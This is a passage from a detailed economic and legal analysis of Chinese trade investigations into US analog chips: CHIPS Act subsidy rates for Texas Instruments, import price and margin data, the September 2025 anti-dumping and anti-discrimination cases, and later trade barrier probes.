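| $4.51 billion of support, analog sales only | 6.4% | 3.2% | 1.6% |

A shorter asset life produces a higher rate because it spreads the subsidy over fewer years. Chipmaking machines become outdated long before the building that houses them, so investigators might use a different life for each. They might also add interest, since a company that gets its money at the start can invest it or borrow less. The table leaves out interest, which would raise every figure.

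The subsidy rate also depends on which sales the grant is divided by. In a case on analog chips, Chinese applicants would want to use Texas Instruments' $14.01 billion of analog sales, which raises the ten-year rate from 0.9% to 1.1%, above the threshold. That calculation assigns the whole grant to analog chips. The company reports that its Lehi factory mainly supports its embedded processing business, which makes the digital chips that control devices, so investigators should first remove Lehi's share of the grant.

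Dividing the whole grant by sales to Chinese customers would be a worse mistake, because the grant supports chips that the company sells all over the world. Sales to Chinese customers were $3.78 billion in 2025, or 21% of revenue, so this method would give a rate of 4.2%. If investigators attributed 21% of the grant to those sales, the rate would be 0.9% again.

Investigators could reasonably use a smaller sales figure if they could trace chips to the factories that received the money. If the three funded factories produced a hypothetical $5 billion of chips a year, the grant would be worth 3.2% of their sales. But MOFCOM would also have to show that China was importing chips from those factories, and Texas Instruments makes more than 80,000 products at plants in several countries.

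Using Texas Instruments' own accounts avoids some of these choices. Companies charge the cost of a factory against their profits gradually, as depreciation. CHIPS Act support reduces the recorded cost, and so reduces the depreciation charge each year. Texas Instruments reported reductions of $45 million in 2023, $159 million in 2024 and $353 million in 2025. Those amounts equal about 0.3%, 1.0% and 2.0% of each year's revenue.

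These are probably the most useful estimates, because they are based on the assets the company had in use. MOFCOM would not have to accept them, and the rate may rise further as the company puts more of its new equipment into use. The $105 million in grants proposed for Analog Devices would have been almost negligible. Spread over ten years, they would have come to $10.5 million a year, or about 0.1% of the company's annual revenue of more than $9 billion.

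Since an anti-subsidy duty is capped at the subsidy, even a successful case might have added only about 2% to the price of Texas Instruments' chips, or two cents on a $1.00 voltage regulator. An anti-dumping duty could be much higher, which gave Chinese chipmakers a good reason to prefer an anti-dumping case.

### Had the money arrived when prices fell?

The Chinese complaint was about harm that had already happened, and the relevant prices fell from 2022 to 2024. Very little CHIPS Act money reached the mature-node chipmakers in that time.

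President Biden signed the act in August 2022. The tax credit covered only property that companies put into use from 2023 onwards, and they could not claim it until they filed their tax returns. Texas Instruments received no cash benefit in 2023. In 2024 it received $588 million, all through lower taxes, and its first direct funding came in 2025. GlobalFoundries did not have a final award until November 2024, and Microchip and Analog Devices had none.

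According to accounting figures, the support reduced Texas Instruments' costs in 2023 by about a quarter of a cent per dollar of sales. If the company cut its prices by 10% that year, the subsidy could have covered only a small fraction of the cut.

However, companies can respond to a subsidy before they receive it. From August 2022, any chipmaker ordering equipment could expect to recover a quarter of the price. In 2023, a year before it received any cash, Texas Instruments was already recording lower costs, and it spent $5.1 billion on factories and equipment.

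A 2026 working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, cited by the Congressional Research Service, found that companies in the US chip industry began hiring in anticipation of government money as early as June 2021, when the Senate passed an earlier bill. GlobalFoundries committed to a second factory in Malta, New York, the following month. Local media later reported that it was waiting for the CHIPS Act to pass before submitting its construction plans.

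This is good evidence that expected subsidies affected investment, but weaker evidence that they affected prices, because a factory under construction does not add chips to the market. Texas Instruments was still increasing production at its new factories in Sherman and Lehi in 2025, so much of their output came too late to explain the earlier price falls.

Expected subsidies could have affected prices more directly. Manufacturers often keep the same chip in a product for years, so a chipmaker building new factories might cut prices before they open to win customers for their output. This would be easier if it knew the government would pay part of the construction costs. But Texas Instruments made an operating profit of $7.3 billion on revenue of $17.5 billion in 2023, and could have afforded large price cuts without any subsidy. To show that the subsidy caused any price cuts, MOFCOM would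 need evidence such as internal pricing documents or investment plans.

The Chinese argument may have some support in the SCM Agreement, whose definition of a subsidy includes potential transfers of money, such as loan guarantees. A binding promise of a grant might therefore count before the government pays. A preliminary memorandum would be a much weaker basis for the argument, since either side can withdraw from it.

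Chinese chipmakers would have had a stronger subsidy claim if they had waited. In the European dairy case, MOFCOM measured subsidies over a recent 12-month period. For a chip case opened in early 2025, that period would probably have been 2024, when Texas Instruments' support was worth about 1.0% of revenue, almost exactly the legal minimum. A case covering 2025 would have exceeded the minimum more easily, but the applicants would then have had to explain how support that mostly arrived in 2025 and 2026 had lowered prices since 2022.

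## Whether US imports harmed Chinese chipmakers

The prices of some American chips in China roughly halved between 2022 and 2024, according to the Chinese chipmakers who applied for an anti-dumping case in July 2025. Their figures are the most detailed public evidence of harm, since the January complaint about subsidies came with none. The figures suggest that American suppliers cut prices sharply and gained market share, but it is less clear how much this hurt Chinese chipmakers, who also faced a glut and competition from one another. Nothing reported from the application connects the price cuts to the CHIPS Act.

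### The applicants' figures

The Jiangsu Semiconductor Industry Association, acting for the domestic industry, reported that China's imports of the chips in question rose by 37% between 2022 and 2024, while their average price fell by 52%. MOFCOM repeated both figures when it opened the case and described them as preliminary evidence from the applicant. It had not yet questioned the American companies.

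The figures cover two kinds of analog chip made on processes of 40 nanometres or above. Interface chips pass signals between parts of a system, such as the electronic controls in a car. Gate drivers switch power transistors on and off, for example in a computer's power supply. The case does not cover voltage regulators, amplifiers or microcontrollers. In *China's semiconductor strategy*, an analysis for the consultancy Sinolytics, Catarata (2025) argues that the 40-nanometre threshold matches what Chinese manufacturers can make. The applicants probably picked products in which they compete directly with American companies, and the prices of other mature chips may have moved differently.

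China imported 37% more chips from American suppliers in 2024 than in 2022, but the price per chip fell by 52%, so its total spending on them fell by about 34%.

| Interface and gate-driver chips | 2022 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imports from the US (billion chips) | 1.16 | 1.59 | +37% |
| Average price (yuan) | 3.33 | 1.60 | −52% |
| Value of imports from the US (billion yuan) | 3.86 | 2.54 | −34% |
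| US share of all imports | 47.8% | 62.1% | +14.3 points |
| Imports from other countries (billion chips) | 1.27 | 0.97 | −23% |

The US volumes and import shares come from TrendForce's *China Opens Analog Chip Dumping Probe Against TI, Broadcom and Others* (2025), which relied on the Chinese outlets Yicai Global and ijiwei. The 2024 price comes from the brokerage Soochow Securities, as reported in Wei's *China Probe on US Analog Chips Could Unlock USD350 Million Market* (2025). The other figures are calculated from these, assuming that the import shares are based on the number of chips rather than their value.

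The volumes are probably estimates too. The Office of Trade Remedy Compliance lists the chips under customs code 8542.39.90, part of a heading for integrated circuits other than processors, memory chips and amplifiers. Customs records under that code would not show how many were interface chips or gate drivers. The applicants must have had some way to separate these chips from the rest, but the public accounts of the application do not describe it.

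The chips are also a small part of the market. Wei puts Chinese demand in 2024 at 3.5 billion analog chips, a third of them from domestic firms, and the whole Chinese analog market in 2025 at more than 350 billion yuan. The first figure presumably covers only the types under investigation, since otherwise the two would imply an implausible price of 100 yuan a chip. If so, the American imports at issue, worth about 2.5 billion yuan ($350 million), equal roughly 0.7% of China's analog market.

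Even that value is uncertain. 陳 (2025) reports an estimate by the research firm Bernstein that the affected products bring in 11.4% of Texas Instruments' revenue. If the products made up the same share of the company's $3.78 billion in sales to Chinese customers in 2025, they would have brought in about $430 million, more than Soochow's figure for all American suppliers. Bernstein may have used broader categories, and Texas Instruments makes some of its chips outside the United States.

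A much larger increase came after the period covered by the application. S&P Global's *Picture This* (2025) reports that Chinese imports of US analog chips in July 2025 were 324.9% higher than a year earlier, a record, though it calls the imports small in the overall context. The association filed its petition that month, and buyers may have been stocking up before any new duties. One month's imports in 2025 also cannot show that Chinese companies had suffered harm by the end of 2024.

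### Market share, prices and profits

The application names four American manufacturers, Texas Instruments, Analog Devices, Broadcom and ON Semiconductor (Onsemi), according to GMT8 Press' *Jiangsu Semiconductor Association* (2025). Catarata says they hold a combined 41% of the Chinese market. TrendForce gives 41% as the average share of US-made products, a slightly different measure because the companies also have factories elsewhere. Dividing 1.59 billion American chips by Soochow's total for Chinese demand gives a share of about 45% in 2024. If 41% is the average for the three years, American suppliers were gaining market share.

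Much of the increase in imports from the United States seems to have displaced chips from other foreign companies. Imports from the United States rose by about 430 million chips, while imports from everywhere else fell by about 300 million, so total imports grew by only 5% or 6%. Chinese producers could also have lost sales or missed out on growth. To find out, MOFCOM would need their annual output and sales, which the published accounts do not include. The public figures support the claim that US imports depressed Chinese prices more strongly than the claim that they took sales from Chinese producers.

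Prices for individual products are better evidence than an average, which also depends on the mix of chips sold. The outlet ijiwei gives prices for three Texas Instruments products. The TCAN1043DRQ1, an interface chip used in vehicles, fell 46%, from 2.10 yuan in early 2022 to 1.13 yuan in late 2024. Two gate drivers fell 50% and 53%. These declines are close to the 52% fall in the average price, so a change in the product mix probably does not explain most of that fall. But Texas Instruments sells tens of thousands of products, and three examples from a report on a dumping complaint may not be typical.

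Chinese chipmakers' profits fell too. According to ijiwei, average gross margins on Chinese analog chips fell by 33.41% in 2024, including falls of 38.76% for interface chips and 22.68% for gate drivers. A gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making a product. TrendForce's summary does not make clear whether these are relative falls or percentage points. A 40% margin would drop to about 27% in the first case and to under 7% in the second.

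Most Chinese analog companies design chips and pay outside factories, called foundries, to make them. They have no underused factories of their own to lower their margins, so the fall in margins probably reflects lower selling prices, unless foundries charged more or the companies wrote off old stock.

Individual companies sounded less troubled than the averages suggest. SG Micro, a large Chinese analog chipmaker, told Yicai that the investigation had little impact on its performance. Another chipmaker, Belling, thought it could help raise local market share. Neither was asked to quantify past harm. Investors were more excited, and SG Micro's shares rose 20% on the first trading day after the announcement before losing 4.7% on the second.

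### How investigators would test the claim

Investigators would start by checking whether American chips undercut similar Chinese ones. The reports on the application contain accusations of undercutting by the Americans but no Chinese prices to compare with American ones.

Imports can also push down domestic prices without being cheaper than domestic products. Suppose a carmaker will pay 2.10 yuan for an American interface chip but only 1.60 yuan for a Chinese equivalent, because it trusts the American brand more. If the American supplier cuts its price to 1.13 yuan, the Chinese company may have to cut its own to 0.90 yuan to keep the order. This is a realistic possibility, since Wei describes strong brand loyalty and long certification processes among industrial and automotive customers.

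The next step is to find out what Chinese producers lost. In October 2025 MOFCOM issued separate questionnaires for foreign exporters, Chinese producers and Chinese importers, according to *Chinese Commerce Ministry distributes questionnaires for anti-dumping probe* (2025) from CCPIT, China's official trade promotion body. Producers can supply figures for sales, stocks and profits. Importers may be able to say why they switched suppliers and whether they would have bought a Chinese chip at any price.

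Finally, investigators have to separate the effect of the imports from the effects of other factors. For example, if a Chinese company's margin fell from 40% to 25%, and weak demand alone would have reduced it to 30%, the imports would account for five of the 15 percentage points lost. That could still count as injury, because imports need not be its only cause.

### Why prices fell

Subsidies directly account for very little of the fall in prices. The price of Texas Instruments' interface chip fell by 0.97 yuan. The company's CHIPS Act support in 2024 equaled about 1% of its revenue, or roughly 0.01 yuan on a chip that sold for 1.13 yuan. Even if the company had passed all of that on to customers, it would explain only about a hundredth of the price cut. Expected payments may have mattered more, but no public evidence shows that they did.

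The glut after the pandemic chip shortage is a much better explanation. During the shortage, customers bought more chips than they needed, then ran down their stocks. On Texas Instruments' July earnings call, chief executive Haviv Ilan said industrial customers had "overbuilt during the previous cycle" (Texas Instruments, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *China launches anti-dumping probe into U.S. analog chips* describes a general oversupply that was already squeezing margins on mature-node chips.

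The glut also makes 2022 a poor starting point. If a chip cost 1.20 yuan before the shortage, rose to 2.10 yuan during it and then fell to 1.13 yuan, its price has fallen 46% from the peak but only 6% from its earlier level. The 1.20 yuan is hypothetical, and the applicants' published figures start too late to show the actual pre-shortage price.

But a glut does not explain why American suppliers sold more chips. China's imports of the American products rose by 12% in 2023 and 22% in 2024, while imports from other countries fell over the two years. If weak demand had been the only cause, all foreign suppliers would probably have sold less. American suppliers appear to have cut prices more than other foreign companies did, or to have offered something else that buyers wanted.

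This fits with reports of a price war. According to Tom's Hardware, Texas Instruments cut prices sharply in 2023 to defend its share of the Chinese market. When demand is weak, a company with its own factories can be better off selling chips at a low price than not making them, because most of a factory's costs remain even when it is idle. But the cuts were unusually large. Ilan said in 2026 that the company's prices typically fall by "a couple of points every year", though he was speaking of its business as a whole.

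A price war led by Texas Instruments would weaken the subsidy complaint. It would support the dumping complaint only if the company charged less in China than in the United States.

Chinese companies may have started the price war. Texas Instruments would have had little need to defend its market share unless competitors were taking it, and those competitors were most likely Chinese chipmakers. China was adding mature-node factories, some with state support, and more foundry capacity makes it easier for chip designers to expand. Wei reports that most local firms make low-end and mid-range products and that fierce competition has narrowed their margins. These firms could have driven one another's prices down even if American prices had stayed the same.

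MOFCOM would therefore need monthly price data to determine who cut prices first. If Chinese prices fell earlier or further than American ones, a ruling against the imports would be open to the same objections as in the electrical steel dispute. The application may contain that comparison, but the published figures do not.

Most plausibly, the glut started the fall in prices, and Texas Instruments then cut its own prices to keep its factories busy and win back customers. Competition among Chinese firms probably added to the pressure. Imports from the US therefore probably hurt some Chinese chipmakers, but the public figures are not good enough to estimate how much. The argument that US subsidies harmed them is far weaker.

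### The recovery in 2026

By 2026 demand was growing again. Texas Instruments' analog revenue rose 26% from a year earlier in the second quarter. Sales to carmakers picked up, led by China, and Ilan credited electric and hybrid vehicles for the growth there. In the third quarter, total revenue rose 28% to $6.055 billion, according to *德州仪器 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 24.25 亿美元* (杨, 2026).

Prices responded more slowly. They held steady in the first half of the year, which Ilan called better than usual, and by July the company had begun to raise them. *Texas Instruments sees China EV surge and rising analog prices* (Chen, 2026) describes these as the company's first analog price increases in years. The company was negotiating with each customer separately and expected higher prices to contribute almost nothing to third-quarter growth. Some customers agree on prices only once a year, at the end of the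 fourth quarter, so the increases could continue into 2027.

Texas Instruments' prices stopped falling even as its subsidies grew. The company received $1.6 billion of CHIPS Act support in the 12 months to June 2026, far more than in 2023 or 2024. This is good evidence that demand can outweigh the subsidies' effect on prices, but the subsidies may still have delayed or limited price rises.

The recovery is also hard to explain if the business cycle alone caused the earlier fall in prices. A price that has fallen by 52% has to rise by 108% to recover. Ilan said that industrial sales were only five or six percentage points below their 2022 peak, yet Texas Instruments had barely started to raise prices. Either customers were paying exceptionally high prices in 2022, or chipmakers have since added enough capacity to keep prices down, or both. Texas Instruments does not publish prices for interface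 chips and gate drivers in China, so those prices may also have moved differently from its average.

Extra capacity could hurt Chinese firms in ways that do not show up in prices. Texas Instruments says that it has enough factory space for the next three years and that customers wait around 15 weeks for its chips, while some competitors quote 52 weeks. A Chinese chipmaker could lose an order because Texas Instruments can deliver sooner, from a factory that the US government helped pay for. That complaint about the CHIPS Act would be more credible than one about prices in 2023, but it would need evidence from 2026 and later.

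### Evidence that could settle the question

Investigators could compare prices for the same chips in China and the United States from about 2019 to see how much of the fall reversed increases from the shortage, and whether Texas Instruments cut prices more in China. To isolate the effect of subsidies, they could compare Texas Instruments with Analog Devices, which had received no CHIPS Act grant, and with European and Japanese suppliers. Similar price cuts at all of them would point to the business cycle. Larger cuts at Texas Instruments would be consistent with a subsidy effect, but also with a decision to compete for market share.

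Internal documents could help show whether the tax credit changed Texas Instruments' decisions. If the company would have built the same factories and charged the same prices without the credit, the subsidy raised its profits but did not harm Chinese competitors through lower prices. If it approved a factory only because of the credit, investigators could estimate how much supply the factory added and when those chips reached China.

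The most useful comparison would be between Chinese chips that compete with US imports and those that face little American competition. If prices and margins fell just as far for both, imports were probably not the main problem. Investigators would also need data on stock levels and foundry prices, which affect Chinese chipmakers' margins whatever American companies charge.

In its questionnaires, MOFCOM asks American companies for data on their sales in China and for a comparison of their costs and profits there with those at home, according to Bloomberg's *China Seeks Sensitive Data From US Firms in Semiconductor Probe* (2025). Full answers could show whether the companies were dumping. But an anti-dumping investigation does not have to establish why a company cut its prices, so MOFCOM could rule for the Chinese chipmakers without determining whether the CHIPS Act contributed to the price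 cuts.

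## The formal cases that followed

China does not appear to have opened an anti-subsidy case on American chips since the January 2025 announcement. Searches of Chinese and English news and published case notices found none. MOFCOM opened two chip cases on 13 September 2025, one for dumping and one for discrimination, and its spokesperson's remarks on them do not mention subsidies. The US Commerce Department's Office of Trade Remedy Compliance helps exporters in both anti-subsidy and anti-dumping cases, but its notice on analog chips mentions only the dumping case.

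The searches did not cover the reports on countervailing cases that China must send to the WTO every six months, so an unnoticed case is possible. It is unlikely, though, because MOFCOM would have had to publish its decision to open one.

China has instead opened four cases of other kinds that relate to chips or US technology policy. No ruling is known in any of them.

| Type of case | Opened | Subject | Deadline |
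|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-dumping | 13 September 2025 | Interface and gate-driver chips from the United States | 13 September 2026, or 13 March 2027 if extended |
| Anti-discrimination | 13 September 2025 | US tariffs, export controls and other measures on Chinese chips | 13 December 2025, unless extended |
| Trade barrier | 27 March 2026 | US measures that disrupt global supply chains | 27 December 2026, after an extension |
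| Trade barrier | 27 March 2026 | US measures that obstruct trade in green products | 27 December 2026, after an extension |

### The anti-dumping case on analog chips

The Jiangsu Semiconductor Industry Association applied for the case on 23 July 2025, and MOFCOM took 52 of the 60 days it normally has to decide. It announced the investigation on a Saturday, the day before trade talks with the United States resumed in Madrid (Feng, 2025, *China Launches Probes of US Chip Sector*). Earlier that Saturday, according to the newsletter Geopolitechs, China had protested against new US sanctions on Chinese companies. The July application came too early to be a response to the September sanctions, but MOFCOM had until about 21 September to decide and may well have picked the day for its effect.

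The spokesperson's explanation also mixed export controls with import prices. MOFCOM first accused Washington of abusing export controls and trying to "maliciously block and suppress" China's chip and AI industries, before turning to the price of imports. Export controls have no bearing on whether a company is dumping. American lawyers could quote the passage in any later dispute to suggest that the case was retaliation, although a WTO panel would mostly look at how the ministry handled the evidence.

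The national industry body, the CSIA, had led the complaints in January. This time a provincial association applied, and the CSIA supported it in a statement quoted by Ma (2025) in *US chip companies such as Broadcom allegedly dumping in China*. The application narrowed the complaint from mature-node chips in general to interface and gate-driver chips. The case covers every company that exports these chips from the United States, not only the four that the application named.

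A duty would depend on where a chip was made, not on who owns the company. A chip's origin can be unclear, because a factory in one country may etch the circuits onto a silicon wafer and a factory in another may cut up the wafer and package the chips. In April 2025 the CSIA advised importers to declare the location of the wafer factory as the origin, according to a commentary by the Chinese law firm Han Kun, *商务部双轨反制出击，对美芯片产业启动反倾销与反歧视调查* (2025). Under that advice, a chip etched in Texas and packaged in Malaysia would count as American.

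The rule gives companies with factories in several countries a way to avoid part of a duty. Texas Instruments has plants in North America, Europe, Japan and elsewhere in Asia. If one of the plants outside North America could make the same interface chip, the company could supply Chinese customers from there and use its American factories for other markets. Changing the chip slightly to take it outside the case would be riskier. In China's first anti-circumvention case, which ended in September 2025, MOFCOM extended an existing duty on American optical fibre to a similar type that exporters had been selling instead.

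MOFCOM set calendar year 2024 as the period for measuring dumping and 2022 to 2024 as the period for measuring injury. It sent companies its questionnaires on 22 October 2025, with answers due on 28 November. CCPIT noted the usual warning about incomplete answers, so the American companies had to either give the Chinese government detailed figures on their costs and profits or risk a duty based on the applicants' numbers.

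The choice of 2024 also excludes later price changes from the calculation. Texas Instruments announced its third round of price increases of 2026 in a letter to customers on 1 September, after letters in March and May, according to Shanghai Securities News (2026), *今年第三轮！模拟芯片大厂涨价*. The company's average prices held steady in the first half, so the earlier letters had either a small or a delayed effect. If MOFCOM imposed a duty in 2027, it would base the duty on prices charged up to three years earlier, and importers would pay it on chips that had since become more expensive. The companies could then ask for a review.

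### The alleged margin of over 300%

The Jiangsu association alleged dumping margins of more than 300%. A margin over 100% can look like a mistake, since nobody can cut a price by more than 100%. But investigators divide the price difference by the export price, which is the smaller of the two numbers:

dumping margin = (normal value − export price) ÷ export price

Suppose a chip has a normal value of $1.00 and an American company exports it to China for $0.25. The $0.75 difference is three times the export price, so the margin is 300%. The company is charging Chinese customers 75% less than the normal value. The voltage regulator that sells for $1.00 at home and $0.80 in China has a margin of 25%.

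This method makes the margin equal to the duty that would close the gap. A 300% duty on a $0.25 chip is $0.75, which raises the importer's cost to $1.00 before other taxes.

The allegation is hard to reconcile with the applicants' own price figures. They put the average import price of the American chips at 1.60 yuan in 2024. A margin of 300% would require a normal value of 6.40 yuan, almost twice the 3.33 yuan that Chinese buyers paid in 2022, near the peak of the shortage. If American customers had still been paying 3.33 yuan in 2024, the margin would have been 108%. The fall in Chinese prices therefore cannot account for the alleged margin by itself, and American customers would also have had to pay far more than Chinese customers did in 2022.

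Costs raise a similar doubt. In the first half of 2025, production costs were about 40% of Texas Instruments' analog revenue, so an average analog chip that sold for $1.00 cost about $0.40 to make. At a price of $0.25, the company would have lost $0.15 on each chip. A chipmaker with idle factories may accept such a loss for a while because much of the cost is fixed, and some chips have much higher margins than others. It is less likely that several companies priced chips this low across two whole product categories for a year.

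The applicants may have used a poor measure of the normal value. Published accounts of the application do not explain how they calculated it, but outsiders cannot see what Texas Instruments charges an American carmaker. They can see the prices on electronics distributors' websites, and small orders cost far more per chip than large ones. Suppose a distributor charges $1.00 for a single chip, while a large American customer pays $0.30 and a large Chinese customer pays $0.25. Comparing the Chinese customer's price with the distributor's gives a margin of 300%, while comparing it with the American customer's gives 20%.

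WTO rules require investigators to allow for differences in quantity and in the stage of the supply chain where a sale takes place. They also let investigators estimate a normal value from production costs plus a reasonable profit if there are too few suitable sales in the home market. MOFCOM could therefore calculate a very different dumping margin from the applicants', and it would need a margin of only 2% to keep the case going. A margin of 20% would still be serious, and ten times the subsidy rate that Texas Instruments' accounts imply for 2025.

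For comparison, in September 2026 MOFCOM found preliminary margins of 80.8% to 99.2% for Japanese exporters of dichlorosilane, a gas that chipmakers use to deposit thin films on wafers. Those margins are very high, and the chip applicants alleged margins more than three times as large.

### Where the case stands

The first deadline passed on 13 September 2026, and it is unclear whether the case is still open. Searches of Chinese and English news found no preliminary or final ruling, extension, suspension or termination. The searches did not cover MOFCOM's case file, which would settle the question.

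The ministry could have extended the case to 13 March 2027, but the lack of any coverage is a reason to doubt that it did, though not proof. The ministry normally announces such extensions. On 10 September it extended its anti-dumping case on American and Mexican pecans, which it had opened 12 days after the chip case, and Xinhua published the notice in full the same afternoon. An extension of the much more prominent chip case would probably have attracted more coverage.

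China may instead have ended the case under its trade truce with the United States. The White House announced that China would terminate investigations of US companies in the semiconductor supply chain, according to *China to suspend some rare earth curbs, probes on U.S. chip firms* (Lowenkron, 2025). The American law firm Fredrikson includes the anti-dumping investigations in its summary of that commitment. These mostly American accounts describe only what China promised. Chinese regulations require MOFCOM to publish a notice when it terminates an anti-dumping case, and no such notice has been found.

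MOFCOM announced other concessions during the same period. In November 2025, it said it would lift the duties of 33.3% to 78.2% that it had imposed on American optical fibre two months earlier, according to China Briefing's *US and China Reach Trade Concessions Following Trump-Xi Meeting* (2025). If the ministry had formally ended the chip case then, it would have had little reason not to announce that too.

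Public databases do not make clear whether the case is still open. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, lists the questionnaire deadline of 28 November 2025 as the last step. Global Trade Alert, a database of trade measures, lists no date for a duty taking effect, but its entry has not been updated since the day the case opened. Texas Instruments names no Chinese case in the note on legal contingencies in its accounts for the second quarter of 2026. It says only that it is subject to various proceedings and does not expect them to have a material effect, which could be true whether the case was open or closed.

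MOFCOM opened the dichlorosilane case on 7 January 2026 and required importers to pay deposits from 8 September, eight months later. At that speed, it would have issued a preliminary ruling on the chips in May 2026. The ministry can work more slowly, as it did in the European dairy case, but it seems to have taken no public step in the chip case after November 2025, when the truce took effect. It most likely stopped active work on the case without publishing a formal decision, though this is an inference and the ministry could still publish a notice that contradicts it.

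For Chinese companies that buy these chips, the practical position is simpler. No deposit or anti-dumping duty is known to apply to them.

### The anti-discrimination investigation

The second case of 13 September 2025 concerns the US government's conduct, not the prices that American companies charge. MOFCOM's notice lists four groups of measures:

- Tariffs on Chinese products, including chips, that Washington has imposed since 2018 under Section 301, the US law that allows it to investigate foreign trade practices and respond with tariffs.
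- Export controls since 2022 on chips and chipmaking equipment, and limits on Americans working for Chinese chip projects.
- Restrictions under the CHIPS Act on business and investment in China.
- Guidance from May 2025 against using advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend processors.

The CHIPS Act therefore does appear in a formal Chinese case, but not because of its subsidies. In the September notice, China objects that the act and the rules under it discourage companies from doing business in China. Companies that accept grants must agree to limit their expansion of chipmaking there for ten years. Chinese chipmakers had complained in January that the act made American companies too competitive in China. A ruling on the September objection would not establish anything about that complaint.

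MOFCOM can investigate by questionnaire, hearing or site visit. Han Kun's lawyers describe a fairly loose procedure in which interested parties have 20 days to ask for a hearing and the foreign government has 30 days to ask for talks. The ministry expected to finish within three months but could take longer in special circumstances, according to MLex's *China launches anti-discrimination probe into US measures on IC sector* (2025). Neither MLex nor Han Kun mentions a maximum extension, so the case could stay open for a long time without missing a deadline.

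China has completed one such investigation, which Han Kun calls the first of its kind. MOFCOM opened it in September 2024 after Canada announced a 100% tariff on Chinese electric vehicles and a 25% tariff on Chinese steel and aluminium. In March 2025, MOFCOM ruled that the tariffs were discriminatory in their aims, in how Canada had adopted them and in how they applied. It cited a Canadian consultation document about protecting investment from Chinese imports, found that Canada had not given Chinese companies a proper chance to respond, and noted that the extra tariffs applied only to Chinese goods.

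Twelve days later, China imposed a 100% tariff on Canadian rapeseed oil, oil cake and peas, and 25% on seafood and pork, although Canadian farmers and fishermen had nothing to do with the car tariffs. The American case could end the same way, with duties on soybeans or aircraft parts instead of chips. An anti-dumping duty, by contrast, could fall only on the chips MOFCOM had investigated.

The reasoning from the Canadian case would apply easily to Section 301 tariffs, which also single out Chinese goods. Export controls are harder to call discriminatory, because the United States applies some of them to many countries and defends them on security grounds. But the Chinese law does not define discrimination in any detail, and the ministry that opened the case also decides it, so an American defence would matter more in a WTO dispute than in the Chinese investigation.

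Han Kun's lawyers also argue that these investigations deter other governments. They write that the EU and Japan put off planned measures against China after the Canadian ruling, but they do not name the measures, so the claim is hard to check. They also suggest that MOFCOM could use its findings to support a later list of countermeasures on chips. This is more convincing, since the evidence would be useful whenever China decides to act.

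The three months ended on 13 December 2025, and no ruling, extension or countermeasure is known. The Global Trade Alert entry lists none, but it too dates from the day the case opened. The truce does not clearly require China to end the case, because the White House referred to investigations "targeting US companies" and this one targets US government measures. China could leave the case open and still say that it had kept its promise.

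### The trade barrier investigations

On 27 March 2026 MOFCOM opened two investigations under its rules on foreign trade barriers. One concerns US practices that disrupt global production and supply chains. It appears to cover restrictions on exports of high-tech products to China and on investment between the two countries in key sectors. The other concerns trade in green products and covers limits on Chinese exports to the United States, delays to new energy projects and restrictions on technical cooperation.

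The supply chain case overlaps with the anti-discrimination investigation because high-tech exports include chips and the machines that make them, but the legal questions differ. In the anti-discrimination case, MOFCOM is examining whether Washington treats China worse than other countries. A US practice can be a trade barrier even if it applies to every country alike, as long as it obstructs Chinese trade or investment or breaks a trade agreement. Xinhua reported that the ministry thinks some of the US practices may violate WTO rules. If MOFCOM confirms that, it could take the matter to the WTO or negotiate.

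Neither cheap American chips nor US chip subsidies appear in the published descriptions of the two cases. Both lists are open-ended, so MOFCOM could in theory add subsidies later, but that would make little sense because the anti-subsidy regulations already allow duties on subsidised imports.

The ministry extended the deadline for both investigations from 27 September to 27 December 2026 because of their complexity. AsiaOne's *China extends two trade barrier probes into US till December 27* (2026) reported that the announcements came days after a new round of trade talks between the two countries. Three months is the longest extension the rules allow, so the ministry must publish its conclusions or otherwise end the cases by the new deadline.

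### Why dumping and not subsidies?

Neither the Jiangsu association nor MOFCOM has publicly explained why the complaint about subsidies became a case about dumping. The possible reasons below are inferences from the law and the published figures.

The size of the possible duty probably best explains the choice of a dumping case over a subsidy case. On an American chip imported at 1.60 yuan, a countervailing duty of 2% would add about 0.03 yuan, which few buyers would notice. An anti-dumping duty of 20% would add 0.32 yuan, and one of 300% would add 4.80 yuan. If the aim was to move orders to Chinese suppliers, only a dumping case was likely to achieve it.

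Evidence of dumping was also easier to collect than evidence of subsidies. Chinese companies compete for the same customers as Texas Instruments, so they know roughly what it charges in China, but they know less about its subsidies. Those subsidies barely reached the legal minimum for a subsidy case in 2024. Analog Devices had no final grant, so a subsidy claim against it would have had to rest entirely on the tax credit.

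Diplomacy may have played a part. MOFCOM had to notify Washington of the anti-dumping application but, unlike in an anti-subsidy case, did not have to invite it to talks first. This made it easier to announce the case at short notice on the eve of the Madrid meeting.

China has brought anti-subsidy cases over American animal feed and solvents and European dairy products while heavily subsidising its own industries. Its support for its own chipmakers therefore may not explain why it avoided a subsidy case over chips. Still, chips are a more sensitive industry than dairy, and a ruling that factory grants are unfair would be awkward for a government that gives them.

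None of these reasons fully explains why the applicants did not ask for both kinds of case. Chinese steelmakers asked for both in 2009, and an industry can use much of the same injury evidence in each. Chipmakers had complained about subsidies in January, and Congress raised the US tax credit the same month the Jiangsu association applied. The most likely explanation is that a subsidy case would have required a good deal of extra work, and carried some risk of losing at the WTO, for a duty too small to matter.

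The applicants could still file an anti-subsidy case. Texas Instruments' CHIPS Act support has grown since 2024, so the subsidy rate would clear the minimum more easily, but injury would now be harder to prove because the company has been raising its prices.

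## How US and Chinese chip subsidies compare

On 23 December 2024, 24 days before MOFCOM's statement, the US trade representative's office (USTR) opened an investigation into Chinese mature-node chips. It complained that state support was letting Chinese companies sell chips too cheaply, and Chinese chipmakers soon made a similar complaint about American companies. Chinese chipmakers appear to receive far more public support than American ones relative to their sales, though estimates of the gap vary widely. This difference does not prevent China from bringing a case against American subsidies.

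### The US case against Chinese chips

USTR opened the investigation under Section 301 on its own initiative. It covered mature-node chips, including those inside products such as cars and medical devices, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *USTR Schedules Additional Section 301 Tariffs on Chinese Semiconductors*. It also covered silicon carbide substrates, the wafers used to make some power chips.

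Fortune's *The U.S. launches investigation of Chinese-made chips* (2024) reported that Katherine Tai, then the US trade representative, said Chinese policy was helping companies to expand quickly and offer "artificially lower-priced chips". Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo added that two-thirds of US products contained Chinese mature-node chips, and that about half of companies did not know whether theirs did. The second figure makes the first less certain, and neither shows that subsidies lowered the chips' prices.

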